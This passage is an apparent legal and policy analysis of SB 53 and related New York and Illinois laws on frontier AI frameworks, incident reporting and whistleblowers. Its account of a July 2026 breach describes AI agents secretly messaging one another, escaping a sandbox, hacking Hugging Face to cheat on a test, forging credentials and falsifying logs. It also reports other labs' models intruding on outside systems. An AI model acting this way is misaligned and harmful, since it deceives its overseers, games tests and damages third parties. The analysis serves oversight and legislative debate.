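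During the 30 days from 5 March to 4 April, the public may still be reading the old version of the framework while Halden follows the new one, and SB 53 does not settle which version binds the company. The attorney general could argue that a company must comply with the framework on its website. Halden's release report might also mislead readers if it described the company's compliance without mentioning the change. A cautious company would publish the new version before the release.

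Halden could also have made its promise harder to withdraw. A framework must explain how the company updates it, so Halden could have used its framework to promise 60 days' public notice before weakening any commitment, including the notice rule itself. SB 53 makes such a promise enforceable but does not require companies to make one.

### What New York adds

The two states' framework duties differ slightly, although Morrison Foerster called them identical. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics, while California requires it to describe only how it approaches them. New York's wording restores part of what California's legislature removed in 2025.

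The wording matters more in New York because the new office in the Department of Financial Services could use its rulemaking power to specify how much detail a framework needs. The law allows the office to add further requirements, including sending frameworks to the office and releasing information after an incident. The office could plausibly use the same power to require companies to keep old versions online and list every change.

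The office also has more control over internal-use summaries. A company needs the office's agreement to submit them on a schedule other than every three months. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

The ownership filing gives details about a developer's owners but nothing about safety. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or who did in the past five years. A publicly traded one must list only owners of 50% or more. The office will publish the names of the companies that file, so the public will be able to see which companies accept that they are large frontier developers. SB 53 does not require a public list of developers. Because New York's large developers pay for the office, it should not have to compete with other state programs for money.

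These powers do not include setting safety standards. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes, who also introduced the amended RAISE Act, proposed to change that in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). His bill would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028, with the aim of preventing "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and to review the standards every year. It would revive the idea behind the release ban that Hochul rejected, but a regulator would define what is unreasonable before any case reached a court.

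California's government has moved in the same direction. In a press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office recommended that "the state, not companies themselves" set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies still write their own standards under SB 53, but the recommendation comes from the governor who signed that law only 14 months earlier.

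### Who has published a framework, and how good it is

Anthropic was the first major company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). On 19 December 2025 it released a Frontier Compliance Framework covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, and would keep its older, better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document setting out what it considers best practice.

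All five companies that Brookings names have published frameworks of some kind. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counted twelve developers worldwide that had done so and collected every public version. The twelve also include the South Korean company Naver and Elon Musk's xAI. Three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, had not published a framework by June 2026. Whether SB 53 requires them to publish one depends on their revenue and how much computing power they have used.

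The most detailed grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts reviewed the evidence and graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. One area, safety frameworks, has four indicators, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyzes them, treats them and governs the process.

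| Company | Safety-framework grade | Framework versions | Weakened or voided a pledge to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 9 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 4 | Yes |
| Meta | C- | 2 | Yes |
| xAI | D | 5 | Not named |

The grades and the last column are from the Future of Life Institute, and the version counts are from Zhu. The nine versions counted for Anthropic are of its voluntary policy.

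The experts based these grades on their own standards, which are stricter than SB 53, so a company could earn a D and still fully comply with section 22757.12. One of the experts founded Encode, which sponsored the bill. The grades also reflect more than published frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published one, but each got a D-, largely because the experts gave them credit for Chinese regulation.

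The experts' specific criticisms are more useful, because several match the statutory topics and show how little the law requires on them. They urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. SB 53 requires a framework to describe internal governance, and a framework that openly gives leaders this power meets that requirement. The experts found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to the decision about whether to release a model. The law requires xAI to describe how it reviews its assessments as part of that decision, but does not require it to base the decision on the results. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement. The company might be out of compliance if its framework contains too little about governance to count as describing it.

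### The promises that companies weakened

The last column of the table shows the retreat imagined in Halden's case. The Future of Life Institute reported that all four leading American companies had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approached a danger line, and that some had made the pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

Anthropic's change is the best documented. In February 2026 it released version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, which dropped the commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explaining that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities".

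This is a serious argument against strict promises, and it applies even more to legally binding ones. A company that must pause when a test is positive has a reason to want a negative result, and under SB 53 it usually runs the test itself. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave the simpler reason that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

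SB 53 probably did not apply to the change. Its 30-day rule covers a company's frontier AI framework, and Anthropic had designated a different document as its framework two months earlier. The attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy also counts, because the law's definition of a framework covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic could answer that the law requires one framework, which the company has published. Even on Anthropic's reading, the law forbids the company to make misleading statements about whether it follows the voluntary policy, because those are statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

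Gallagher, who writes from the viewpoint of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies, says that the compliance framework is much thinner than the voluntary one and that it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic may have had ordinary reasons for keeping two documents, since one has to serve several regulators. But the law also rewards this arrangement, because the state can sue over every precise promise in the binding document, while the same promise in the voluntary document carries much less legal risk.

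When it published the compliance framework, Anthropic said SB 53 would ensure that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". When the company changed its own policy in February, it voluntarily published a marked-up comparison of the old and new versions, as it has for every revision since version 2.2. SB 53 would not have required this comparison even for a change to the binding compliance framework, because the justification a company must publish need not list what changed.

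Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions to test whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn about the material changes. The study counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold or strength. For 64% of material changes, the company's account left out which commitment had changed, the direction of the change, or both. For 30%, it gave no sign of the change.

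Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies were more likely to leave these changes out, with 70% of weakenings failing the stricter test, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced with altered text under the same web address or version label.

These numbers describe revisions from several years, many of them before SB 53 took effect, so they do not show that companies broke the law. They also depend heavily on judgment. An AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu individually checked 244 of the 710 entries, and no second person coded them independently. Zhu's rules counted a commitment as weaker when a revision strengthened it in one way and weakened it in another, which raises the share of weakenings. But the main legal point does not depend on the exact percentages. A company can publish a new framework,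 honestly explain its overall purpose, and leave readers to find the dropped commitments themselves.

Finding changes to a framework requires the old text, and SB 53 does not require companies to keep it available. Anthropic's compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. According to Zhu, the company publishes an itemized list of the changes but has withdrawn the three earlier texts. Outsiders can therefore read Anthropic's list of changes to this legally binding document but cannot check it against the earlier versions.

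### Releases that may have broken a framework

The clearest mismatch between a promise and a release happened too early for the law to apply. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. After 1 January 2026, a case like this would be fairly easy to bring, because the promise contained a number and the company had published the result. xAI's explanation would be weak unless the framework exempted coding models.

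The first public complaint under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developers, hiding their abilities or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

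OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report that came with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts.

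The critics answered both points. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not seem ambiguous to him, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler agreed, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model had already led the world's rankings for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

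If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably believed it had complied with its framework, it did not break the ban on misleading statements. The duty to comply with the framework has no good-faith exception, so there OpenAI would need a court to accept its reading of the text. If OpenAI's clarification merely explained what the framework had always meant, the company needed to do nothing more. But if the clarification narrowed the rule, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI had 30 days to publish a revised framework with a justification, which a paragraph in a model's safety report would not satisfy.

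The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place for large-scale internal use.

Google's case concerned what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released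 Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

If so, Google's release report was a week late. If Google's account is right, the question is whether the update was a "substantially modified" version of the old model. SB 53 leaves companies to explain in their frameworks how they decide that. Either way, a jump of more than 50 percentage points is hard to reconcile with Google's promise unless the additional tests fulfilled it. They may have, but when Google stated that the tests confirmed the model was safe, it did not say what it tested or found.

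A company can also describe its risks inaccurately without breaking a specific promise, for example by publishing a risk report that understates how much AI is speeding up its research.

An understatement of this kind violates SB 53 only if it is material, concerns catastrophic risk or its management, and falls outside the good-faith exception. Faster progress is relevant to catastrophic risk because it leaves less time to test models and build safeguards, but a company could reasonably get such an estimate wrong. An outsider would usually need the company's internal data to show the error, and SB 53 does not require companies to share that data.

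Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee analyzed SB 53 in 2025, has said it is unclear whether companies are complying. Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this difficulty, saying enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The complaints against OpenAI and Google came from a small nonprofit that compared public documents. That method can catch a missing report or contradictory statements, but it cannot show whether a company ran a test it promised to run internally.

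## Incident reporting, tested on the Hugging Face breach

Incident reporting gives the state information that outside watchdogs lack, because developers must tell officials when something has gone seriously wrong. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that reporting has to be compulsory because companies might otherwise keep bad news private. Real events can also settle disagreements about AI risks that argument alone cannot.

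Before SB 53, companies shared such news voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to tell one another about threats and vulnerabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the details of that agreement unclear and found no OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents.

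In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. State officials concluded that California's new reporting duty did not apply.

### What a developer must report

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words. In the California text that the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, the term covers:

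1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

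Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. If thieves steal a model's weights, the developer need not report the theft until someone is hurt. Property damage counts only above $1 billion, so a loss of control that causes $900 million in damage and injures nobody is not reportable, although one that injures a single person is. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own, broader definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, which also counts stolen weights if the theft leads to property damage.

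The same gap weakens the shortest deadline. A developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority after discovering that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. If terrorists stole a model's weights and were days from using them, SB 53 would set no 24-hour deadline because nobody would have been hurt yet, though a sensible company would call the police anyway.

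| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First yearly summary due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

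The deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait until it finishes its own investigation. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also starts its deadline at reasonable belief.

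The report is short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes a confidential portal where developers file incident reports and members of the public can too. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's. Cal OES or the attorney general may send developers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security. Californians cannot obtain the reports through public records requests.

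From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymized and aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Few companies train frontier models, so hiding the source of an unusual incident may mean leaving out most of the informative details. Unlike California's law, New York's and Illinois's laws require their agencies to add anything else they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, which leaves room to discuss near misses.

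The office may also let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's, according to the reporting section's text on Counsel Stack. California might then receive no report. New York has a similar option but requires developers to send its office a copy of whatever they file with federal authorities.

### What happened in July 2026

The breach grew out of problems that began two months earlier. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models as agents, with many copies of a model working through tasks on their own. Some agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed in those runs. An internal team noticed signs of both in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security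 team opened an incident the next day and fixed the faults it found. Testing soon resumed, but the leaders in charge did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

The tests measured how well models could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see their full ability. On 8 July the agents set up a new message board. They then broke into Hugging Face to find anything that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August. The agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 28 July that they also got into four accounts on four other online services.

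Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know at the time which model was responsible. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity. The company connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had made widely available on 9 July, accounted for roughly 5%.

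### Whether OpenAI had to report it

The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the deception category could apply. The models had not been released, but a model can be a frontier model before release. In July, Arnold and Llerena found each element of the deception category uncertain. Evidence that came out in August strengthens the case for a reporting duty, though not conclusively.

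#### Deception of the developer

The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which is arguably deceptive. Arnold and Llerena also saw an innocent explanation, that the models may have been using every available means to solve a task. In July the public could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that at least 20% of the agents studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents succeeded in making one command look like another. These falsifications were small and rarely seemed intended to deceive people. The agents meant them for an automated scorer that they wrongly expected to read the transcripts. In a shorter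 summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that one of the worst cases was a malicious code change with a misleading description.

The breach probably meets SB 53's deception element. The law requires deception "against the frontier developer", and does not say that the target must be human. OpenAI uses its scorer as one check on its models, and a false log can mislead anyone who later relies on it. A clearer example, from OpenAI's own chronology, is that on 13 July agents forged administrator credentials for one of its internal services. Presenting a forged credential as genuine is a deceptive way to get past a control.

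#### The exclusion for evaluations

SB 53 excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls. Two news reports described this exclusion too broadly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described the law as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation.

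The exclusion should not have exempted the breach. It applies when a test produces the behavior it was designed to check for, such as when a company gives a model the chance to switch off its own monitoring and lie about it, and the model does so. OpenAI designed its test to measure skill at exploiting software inside a sealed environment, not to make the models falsify logs or attack another company. Some of the earlier conduct also took place in training rather than in an evaluation.

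The background paper for the August hearing makes a different mistake, which is to omit deception from the reporting duty. It says the duty covers death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators who relied on the paper would not have known to ask about deception, the only category that could apply.

#### Materially increased catastrophic risk

This is the hardest element to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any gain in a model's abilities makes the possible consequences of its actions more serious, and that a breach with little damage is far less serious than mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. Hugging Face's analysis found that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, though much more slowly. OpenAI was running the models with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. In later tests, the setup it uses for ChatGPT could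 cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The point about damage can be answered well, because SB 53's test is whether the incident showed that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased, not whether the incident was nearly one. The law's list of catastrophic risks includes conducting a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. The agents did both for several days, against a company that had no part in the test. OpenAI itself called the breach "unprecedented" and a "warning shot".

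Another difficulty is that the model must use deception "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk. If a court read that phrase strictly, the deception itself would have to demonstrate the risk, and a few falsified log entries might not, even though the attack as a whole did. SB 53 also gives no baseline for measuring an increase, so a company that already believed its models could do this might say it learned nothing new about the risk from the breach.

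#### The state's answer

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". Mission Local quotes neither of them saying which reporting requirement the breach failed to meet. Snow spoke 16 days before the evidence of falsified logs became public.

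The state's conclusion is defensible if it rests on the risk element, but weak if it rests on either of the others. OpenAI could reasonably have filed a report or decided not to. That uncertainty is a poor result when a report requires little more than a date and a paragraph. If a company and the state cannot be sure whether such a conspicuous breach qualifies, companies are even less likely to report incidents that attract less attention.

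The state might still learn about the breach from OpenAI's confidential summaries of internal-use risk, since an honest assessment after July would have to discuss it. But the law does not require a company to assess this risk after an incident.

### Voluntary disclosure and its limits

OpenAI told the public far more about the breach than a report under SB 53 would have contained. The company published preliminary findings within two days of its security alert, spoke about the agents' communications at a security conference on 5 August, and released a 37-page technical report on 26 August. It also let in outside investigators: two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

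The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and took no payment. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning. They established from these that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

However, OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their report gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from that last week. The agreement excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and how well the company had investigated and fixed it.

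OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators kept the right to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They said it had not, except where the report noted otherwise.

These limits matter most for the question of when OpenAI should have acted. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it" was still an open question. OpenAI has admitted that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the incident, but the METR and Redwood investigators' terms did not include confirming OpenAI's account. A report under SB 53 would not have settled the question either, because the form has no question about when the company first saw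 signs of trouble.

The disclosures prompted other companies to look for similar events. Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Meta then found that its models had done the same, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

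Anthropic's incidents fit SB 53 even less well than OpenAI's. According to the background paper, the models reached the internet by accident, through a misconfigured test environment. On that account, they did not need to deceive Anthropic to get past its controls, so the deception category would not apply, however much damage they did. California's law did not require Anthropic to tell the state about the intrusions into three organizations' systems.

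### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the breach

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, because it had several ways to trigger a report. The bill that the California Legislature passed in 2024 defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by any of these means:

- a model autonomously behaving in ways that no user requested;
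- theft, escape, inadvertent release or malicious use of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

The breach easily fits two of these descriptions. OpenAI had asked its models to solve a test, not to attack Hugging Face, and the controls meant to keep them off the internet failed. The bill didn't require deception or injury, and it didn't exclude evaluations. Anthropic's incidents would have fit the same two descriptions.

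OpenAI could still have argued that the breach did not meet the bill's requirement of increased risk. The bill's damage threshold for critical harm was $500 million, lower than SB 53's $1 billion but far above the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI could also have argued that the breach revealed an existing danger rather than increasing it. The best reply is that the agents held working credentials to another company's production systems for days, which was itself a new danger.

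Wiener is therefore probably right, although "would have been covered" is more certain than the text supports. His claim also depends on the research model having cost more than $100 million to train, the bill's threshold for coverage. OpenAI has said only that the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

SB 1047 could also have changed the timing of a report. It would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they knew enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. By 5 July OpenAI's security team knew that agents had gained administrator privileges on an internal system. If that was a critical failure of controls that raised the risk of critical harm, a report would have been due by 8 July, the day before the start of the hacking that Hugging Face counted. But the team treated the problem as an ordinary security fault and might not have recognized a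 reportable incident. The bill also did not require the attorney general to act on a report.

### How low the threshold should be

The main argument for a low threshold is that reports are most useful before harm occurs. Officials will hear about an event that kills 50 people whether or not the law requires a report. They are much less likely to hear about a stolen model or a failed safeguard, even though they could still warn other companies at that point. Arnold and Llerena also object that SB 53 doesn't require a report until the company knows whether a model was deceptive and whether risk has increased, although a large part of a report's purpose is to help find those things out.

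A serious objection to making every unrequested action reportable is that a small state office could receive thousands of reports about models taking shortcuts on tests and miss the few that mattered. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone, and METR had already found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

Cost is a weaker objection when the report has only four items. Most of the expense comes from deciding whether an event qualifies, which can be harder under a vague high threshold than under a clear low one. However, a short deadline may take people away from containing the incident.

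Low thresholds could also discourage candid testing. California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that looks less closely will have less to report. Anthropic found its three incidents by voluntarily searching old tests. If each discovery had brought a legal duty to report and a possible fine for reporting late, its lawyers might have advised against the search. A high threshold would only limit the incentive not to look to graver events, where ignorance is more dangerous. Requiring a minimum level of monitoring would address that incentive directly.

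The better design would require a brief notice at a low threshold and a full account at a higher one. The threshold should also depend on facts a company can establish quickly. For example, a duty to report whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission would have covered the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not the far more common case of an agent that cheats on a test without leaving its test environment.

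### Proposed repairs

Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even if nobody is harmed. They would add events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose failures of safety and security. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a similar rule for alerting other countries. Expert help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights and a developer's loss of control would each trigger an alert before anyone had confirmed harm.

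Unreleased models are the other main concern. Developers usually have their most capable models in house before releasing them, and sometimes run them with fewer safeguards. In *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, says most AI regulation is "fundamentally limited" because it does not cover use inside the companies. SB 53 partly covers this use through incident reports and risk summaries. Arnold and Llerena would go further by requiring regular reports on non-public models and setting minimum standards for the assessments behind them, so that a company could not avoid reporting by assessing less.

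They also want reports to answer the questions that outsiders asked in July: how hard it was for the models to get out, how long the company took to notice, whether it had seen similar behavior before, and how soon it warned the victims. For less urgent events, a company could send a simple notice at once and the details after it had contained the problem. Agencies would need the power to investigate when the answers were inadequate.

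Officials also need to be able to act on what they learn. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a government agency get access to the AI system involved in an incident, investigate the causes, and then require all relevant companies to improve their security. This is much closer to how governments treat air crashes than to anything in the three state laws. Arnold and Llerena ask for less. They mainly want states to share reports and internal-use summaries with the federal government, with allies, and, where appropriate, with vulnerable companies and the public.

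Some of these changes have unexpected supporters, including OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 but now wants SB 53 strengthened. Most of them would need a new statute in California, because the Office of Emergency Services can make rules only about which federal requirements count as equivalent. New York's office will have broader power to add reporting requirements from January 2027, and could plausibly require more detail or notice of near misses without new legislation.

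## Whistleblower protection: who is covered and for what

Nearly all the reports described so far come from the companies themselves. Usually only insiders know whether a company skipped a promised test or ignored a bad result. SB 53 therefore protects some employees who report this to the state or their managers.

A dispute at OpenAI in 2024 showed how a company could keep insiders quiet. William Saunders resigned that February from its Superalignment team, which studied how to control very capable future systems. In September he told a Senate hearing that OpenAI gave departing staff an agreement that barred them from criticizing the company or revealing that they had signed. Those who refused to sign would "lose all the equity" they had in the company. Winshell (2025) recounts the testimony in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San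 Francisco Public Press. Saunders and a dozen others from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published an open letter, "A Right to Warn About Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking companies to end such practices.

SB 53 would only partly fix this. It bans contracts that prevent certain employees from reporting dangers to the attorney general. The San Francisco Public Press notes that the law does not mention taking back equity, though a contract that took away employees' shares for making a report would arguably prevent the report. Contracts could still forbid employees to criticize the company in public, and the law does not mention former employees.

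### Who may report what, and to whom

California's SB 53 added a chapter to the Labor Code that protects "covered employees", who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds this definition unclear, and a court may have to decide how broadly to read it. It could cover only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks, or it could extend to anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident.

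Covered employees may report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk that the company's activities create. They may report such a danger even if the company has broken no law. The danger can also come from a general-purpose model below the computing threshold, as long as the company is a frontier developer.

In either case the employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" the report, not proof. An evaluator who finds that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen can report it before anyone falls ill. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, so a foreseeable accident that would kill 30 people does not qualify. The Institute for Law & AI calls the threshold of more than 50 casualties unprecedented and notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to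 even one person.

The employee may report to the attorney general, who runs a hotline, to a federal authority, to a manager, or to another covered employee with the power to investigate. The law does not expressly protect telling a journalist, even in an emergency. It is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, as *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) also points out. The law's list of recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports.

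Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about these rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending one each year. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the complaints and responses every quarter, except for anyone accused in a complaint.

An employee needs only good faith to use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who sincerely reports a poorly founded concern may therefore have no claim under this chapter if the company identifies and punishes them. SB 53 does not prohibit a company from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous complaint, which is easier if only a few people can use the channel. It also does not prohibit a company from having its own lawyers run the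 channel, although their duty is to the company.

### What happens after retaliation

Suppose a company fires an evaluator two weeks after she reports a danger to the attorney general, and says it did so because she missed deadlines. In court, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have fired her over the deadlines anyway.

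A whistleblower who sues can ask for an injunction while the case continues, for example to get her job back. The judge must order appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether refusing would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

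A whistleblower's right to money is less certain. The Institute for Law & AI says that a whistleblower who sues would be entitled to damages, but Luskin objects that SB 53 does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and expects companies to contest this in court. Luskin also says the law permits arbitration agreements, which can move a dispute from open court to a private hearing. Under older law, the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, but SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million does not apply to retaliation.

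### Three people who learn of the same danger

Suppose tests at Merrow, a large developer, show that its new model gives expert help with a dangerous pathogen. Merrow's framework lets executives approve the release anyway, and they intend to. The company has described its tests honestly and broken no law. Three people know about the results and want to warn the attorney general. Ana, an evaluator, ran the tests. Ben, who builds Merrow's billing system, saw the results in an internal discussion. Cora is a self-employed biologist whom Merrow hired for three months to try to get dangerous answers out of the model.

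SB 53 protects Ana, whose job is to assess this risk, but almost certainly not Ben, whose job has nothing to do with it. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers all employees, but only when they report a violation of law. Ben might have another claim if Merrow fired him, because California courts allow suits over dismissals that violate public policy. Luskin thinks this older rule gives employees of AI companies significant rights.

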